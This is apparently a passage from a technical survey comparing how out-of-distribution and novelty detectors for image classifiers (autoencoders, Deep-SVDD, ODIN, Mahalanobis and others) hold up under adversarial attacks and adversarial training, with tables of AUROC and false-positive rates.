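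Direct attacks on autoencoders give much worse results than Song and colleagues' 45% average. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, raised the reconstruction error of normal images and lowered that of outliers. On one-class CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8 steps, a plain autoencoder's AUROC fell from 55.0% to 3.4%. On MNIST, with a limit of 25, it fell from 96.4% to 5.1%. None of six other autoencoder-type detectors kept an AUROC above 15% on CIFAR-10.

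The kind of attack mattered a great deal here too. On MNIST, the same plain autoencoder kept an AUROC of 79.0% when Lo and colleagues tested it on images altered to fool a different model.

AUROCs can fall near zero in Lo and colleagues' tests because they altered the normal images as well as the outliers. Song and colleagues altered only OOD images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the two cases separately for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives average AUROCs over eight OOD sets, with a limit of 8 steps.

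| Detector | Nothing altered | OOD images altered | ID images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector held up better than the top probability when only OOD images were altered, much as it held up better than ODIN in Song and colleagues' test. It did worse than the top probability when only ID images were altered. So which detector looks more robust depends on whether the attacker wants OOD inputs accepted or ID inputs rejected.

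*Killing it with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested Deep-SVDD alongside detectors that use features from a network trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for one-class CIFAR-10, with both normal images and outliers altered by up to 4 steps. PGD is a standard attack, and AutoAttack is a stronger one. APAE is an autoencoder designed to resist attacks.

| Detector | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
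|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-SVDD | 64.8% | 31.7% | 16.6% |
| APAE | 55.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary ImageNet features | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, attack-resistant ImageNet features | 89.7% | 62.4% | 60.6% |

Ordinary deep features gave the best detector on unaltered images but the worst under attack. Features from a network trained to resist attacks gave the best detector under attack, well ahead of Deep-SVDD and the autoencoder, so the weakness comes from how the network learned its features rather than from using deep features.

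Deep-SVDD's AUROC halved when Mirzaei and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack, while that of the resistant features fell by less than two points. PGD had evidently missed many of the changes that would fool Deep-SVDD, so a comparison based on PGD alone would have overstated Deep-SVDD's robustness.

ODIN has also failed in newer tests. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked its score directly on a CIFAR-10 classifier, altering only the OOD images. ODIN's average FPR was 93% with a limit of 2 steps and 99.98% with a limit of 8.

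ROSS, the remedy from Stoica and colleagues, scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median, and gives a bonus to familiar-looking images whose scores vary little. Its best version still accepted 82% of OOD images at the 8-step limit. Adding more noise improved detection under attack but worsened it on unaltered images. In one version, a tenfold increase in noise raised the AUROC under attack from 18.9% to 50.5% but lowered it on unaltered images from 91.2% to 58.8%. Most of the attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself, though attacks on ROSS were weaker in a small trial.

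### The price of a steadier classifier

Adversarial training, the usual defence for classifiers, trains them to correctly label images altered to fool them. Song and colleagues measured how often their attack produced an image that the detector accepted and the classifier labelled as the attacker wished. Adversarial training reduced this rate from 93% to 15% with ODIN and from 62% to 19% with the Mahalanobis detector.

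Adversarially training the classifier makes detection worse on unaltered OOD images. The table lists FPRs for detectors that use the adversarially trained classifier, and the last column gives the average FPR with the ordinary classifier.

| Detector | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet Photos | Average, six sets | Average with ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 65.3% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 81% | 21% |
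| Mahalanobis | 63.5% | 46.0% | 73.1% | 32% | 17% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 61.4% | 58.6% | 52.9% | 38% | 13% |
| Outlier Exposure | 68.7% | 68.6% | 57.6% | 77% | 16% |
| Autoencoder | 56.1% | 53.5% | 93.6% | 34% | 34% |
| Deep-SVDD | 51.6% | 58.6% | 97.9% | 48% | 48% |

On VOC12, both independent detectors now beat all four classifier-based ones. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector is the only classifier-based one that still beats both. The classifier-based group keeps a clear lead only on Internet Photos, where the independent detectors were close to chance from the start. With Tiny-ImageNet as the training set, ODIN rejected every MNIST digit when it used the ordinary classifier, but accepted every one after adversarial training.

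Song and colleagues attribute the drop in OOD detection after adversarial training to overlapping features. When they plotted the features from the last convolutional layer in two dimensions, CIFAR-10 and OOD images were separate for the ordinary classifier but overlapped considerably for the adversarially trained one. To withstand small changes to an image, a classifier must ignore details that those changes can alter, and some of those details may have distinguished the OOD images.

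A two-dimensional plot is only suggestive, and overlap can't explain everything. After adversarial training, ODIN accepted almost all the noise while the Mahalanobis detector still rejected all of it, so the network's features still separated noise from photographs. ODIN may also have done worse because its small change to the image helps only if the classifier's confidence responds to small changes, and adversarial training reduces that response. Another possible cause, according to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, is that adversarial training lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

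Later work also found that adversarial training worsened detection on unattacked images, though the drop was smaller. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 99.1% to 88.2% on house numbers and from 88.5% to 81.4% on CIFAR-100. With both ID and OOD images under attack, AUROC rose from 0.6% to 27.5% on house numbers and from 4.3% to 25.6% on CIFAR-100, still worse than guessing.

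Results for their own detector, AROS, suggest that adversarial training can improve robustness with only a small loss of performance on unaltered images. AROS adds a module to an adversarially trained classifier that pulls the features of slightly altered images back towards a stable point, and it learns to reject artificial outliers made from unlikely combinations of features. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it reached 88.2% on unaltered images and 80.1% under attack. The same design with an ordinary classifier reached 90.1% and 56.7%, so adversarial training lowered the score on unaltered images by about two points and raised the score under attack by more than 23.

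Adversarial training seems to barely reduce autoencoders' performance on unaltered data. In Lo and colleagues' experiments on five datasets, it never lowered a plain autoencoder's AUROC on such data by more than 1.2 points. *ARAE* (2020) even reports better detection, and suggests that ordinary autoencoders rely on fragile low-level details that let them copy any image. But on CIFAR-10, the plain autoencoder in Lo and colleagues' experiments started at 55.0%, close to chance, so its AUROC had little room to fall. Adversarial training raised its AUROC under attack only from 3.4% to 14.5%.

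### When the classifier changes

The 60-point rise in ODIN's average FPR came from changing only the classifier. An engineer who retrains a classifier, for example to improve accuracy or resistance to attack, also changes every detector that relies on it and has to recalibrate and retest them. An autoencoder or Deep-SVDD keeps its scores and threshold as long as the definition of normal data stays the same, but it also needs retraining if the new classifier covers an extra class.

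In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) found the same dependence with newer detectors. They compared 15 of them on four ImageNet classifiers, using images altered to fool the classifier, not the detector. Several strong detectors were barely better than guessing on at least one classifier, though not all on the same one. TriScore combines the size of the logits, how easily the prediction could change, and whether the prediction stays stable when the image is flipped or cropped. It had the highest average AUROC on all four classifiers, but Gursoy and Mansard did not test it against attacks designed to fool it.

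That test also differs in its aim from Song and colleagues' test, in which the detector should flag altered ID images. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) also studied attacks on the classifier in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. Of 16 classifier-based detectors, they judged only the Mahalanobis detector and its relative version even partly robust. Mirzaei and Mathis instead want a detector to keep accepting altered ID images, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for rejecting them unnecessarily. A detector can therefore be robust by one of these standards and fail by the other.

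Deep features don't have to come from the protected classifier. Like an autoencoder, the resistant ImageNet network in Mirzaei and colleagues' experiment can stay the same when the classifier changes. But it detects outliers less well when the normal data contain many classes. With all of CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, its AUROC was 76.6% on unaltered images and 40.2% under attack. APAE, the resistant autoencoder, scored 53.6% and 1.2% on the same task.
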